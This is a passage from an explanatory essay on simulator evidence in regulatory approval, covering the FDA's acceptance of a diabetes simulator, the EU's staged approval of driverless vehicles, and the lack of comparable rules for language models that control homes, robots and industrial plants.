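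*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose metabolism varies as it does among real patients. It also simulates the errors of commercial glucose sensors and how insulin pumps deliver doses. A controller that performed well in the simulator could go straight to human trials, which were still required before it could be sold.

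The FDA's decision was easier to justify than approving a car based on simulation results would be. Animals are imperfect models of people, so the simulator only had to be good enough to replace another model. The next step was also a supervised trial, where medical staff could intervene if the simulator had been wrong.

Its developers improved the simulation of dangerously low blood sugar in a 2013 version, and a later version let a patient's sensitivity to insulin change over the day. The original simulator did not test controllers against that daily change, which is one reason the human trials were still necessary.

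The FDA has also issued more general guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). A manufacturer first states the question and what the model will contribute to the answer. It then judges the risk of relying on the model by how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and by how serious a wrong decision would be. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence that the model is credible. For the tank, a simulator that helps an engineer choose which faults to try on real equipment would need less support than one that provides the only evidence that the tank won't overheat.

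This guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not stand-alone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a simulator like *RoboWorld*, which generates video with a neural network. A US law of December 2022 removed the general requirement to test medicines on animals and named computer models among the alternatives, but it did not remove the need for human trials.

### Leaving some uncertainty for the road

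The European rules for driverless vehicles have no exact equivalent of a supervised medical trial between simulator testing and ordinary use. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the 2022 regulation does not resolve the uncertainty about how these vehicles behave. The regulation restricts where they may operate, requires tests of how the whole system behaves rather than how its parts work, and moves much of the remaining assessment to public roads. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

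The criticism fits the regulation's own provisions. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious accidents without delay and certain other problems within a month. It must also show once a year that the vehicle's safety in use is consistent with the assessment made before sale, which would be unnecessary if that assessment were conclusive.

No approval process could have confirmed such a low death rate before self-driving cars went on sale, because neither test drives nor simulated miles can practically do so. If regulators refused approval until all doubt was gone, they would refuse it indefinitely, and would also keep out any vehicle that is in fact safer than human drivers.

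Regulators should approve vehicles in stages and expand their use only as the evidence improves. The EU already does some of this. Since 2022, it has limited registrations of each fully automated vehicle type to 1,500 a year. The Commission now considers it appropriate to lift the limit first for valet parking, where an amendment caps the speed at 30 km/h.

A fleet of 1,500 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 75 million miles a year. At the American human rates from the RAND study, we would expect about 143 reported crashes and fewer than one death over that distance. The first year could show whether ordinary crashes are unusually common, but showing that the cars match the human death rate would take almost four years without a death. The limit reduces the harm a bad design can do, but it slows the collection of evidence about the rarest accidents.

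Eriksson compares staged approval to an experiment, but even with monitoring it lacks two protections found in clinical trials. Unlike patients in a trial of an insulin controller, pedestrians have not agreed to take part. Such a trial also normally has rules for stopping early, whereas the regulation's reporting rules set no accident rate at which the vehicles must come off the road. Staged approval would be easier to defend if the authority set that limit in advance, along with the evidence needed to move to the next stage.

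### Homes, robots and industrial plants

No comparable rule appears to exist on simulator evidence for language models that control homes, robots or industrial plants. General product-safety law still applies to the equipment. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning. The EU's AI Act classes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, and requires testing against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Neither law has a detailed procedure for judging whether a simulator is credible, as the vehicle regulation does.

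ISO/PAS 34506 may help some other industries, since Highways News reports that its principles could also apply to ships and aircraft. The five properties in the European regulation would suit a simulated water tank too, as the examples above show. Approval of a fixed system for stated conditions would be harder to transfer. A vehicle manufacturer has to identify the approved driving software with a number and define where the vehicle may operate. If a language model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can update it without any change to the tank, and a user can ask it for things that no tester considered. A similar approval for the tank would have to name the exact version of the model and of the rest of its control software.
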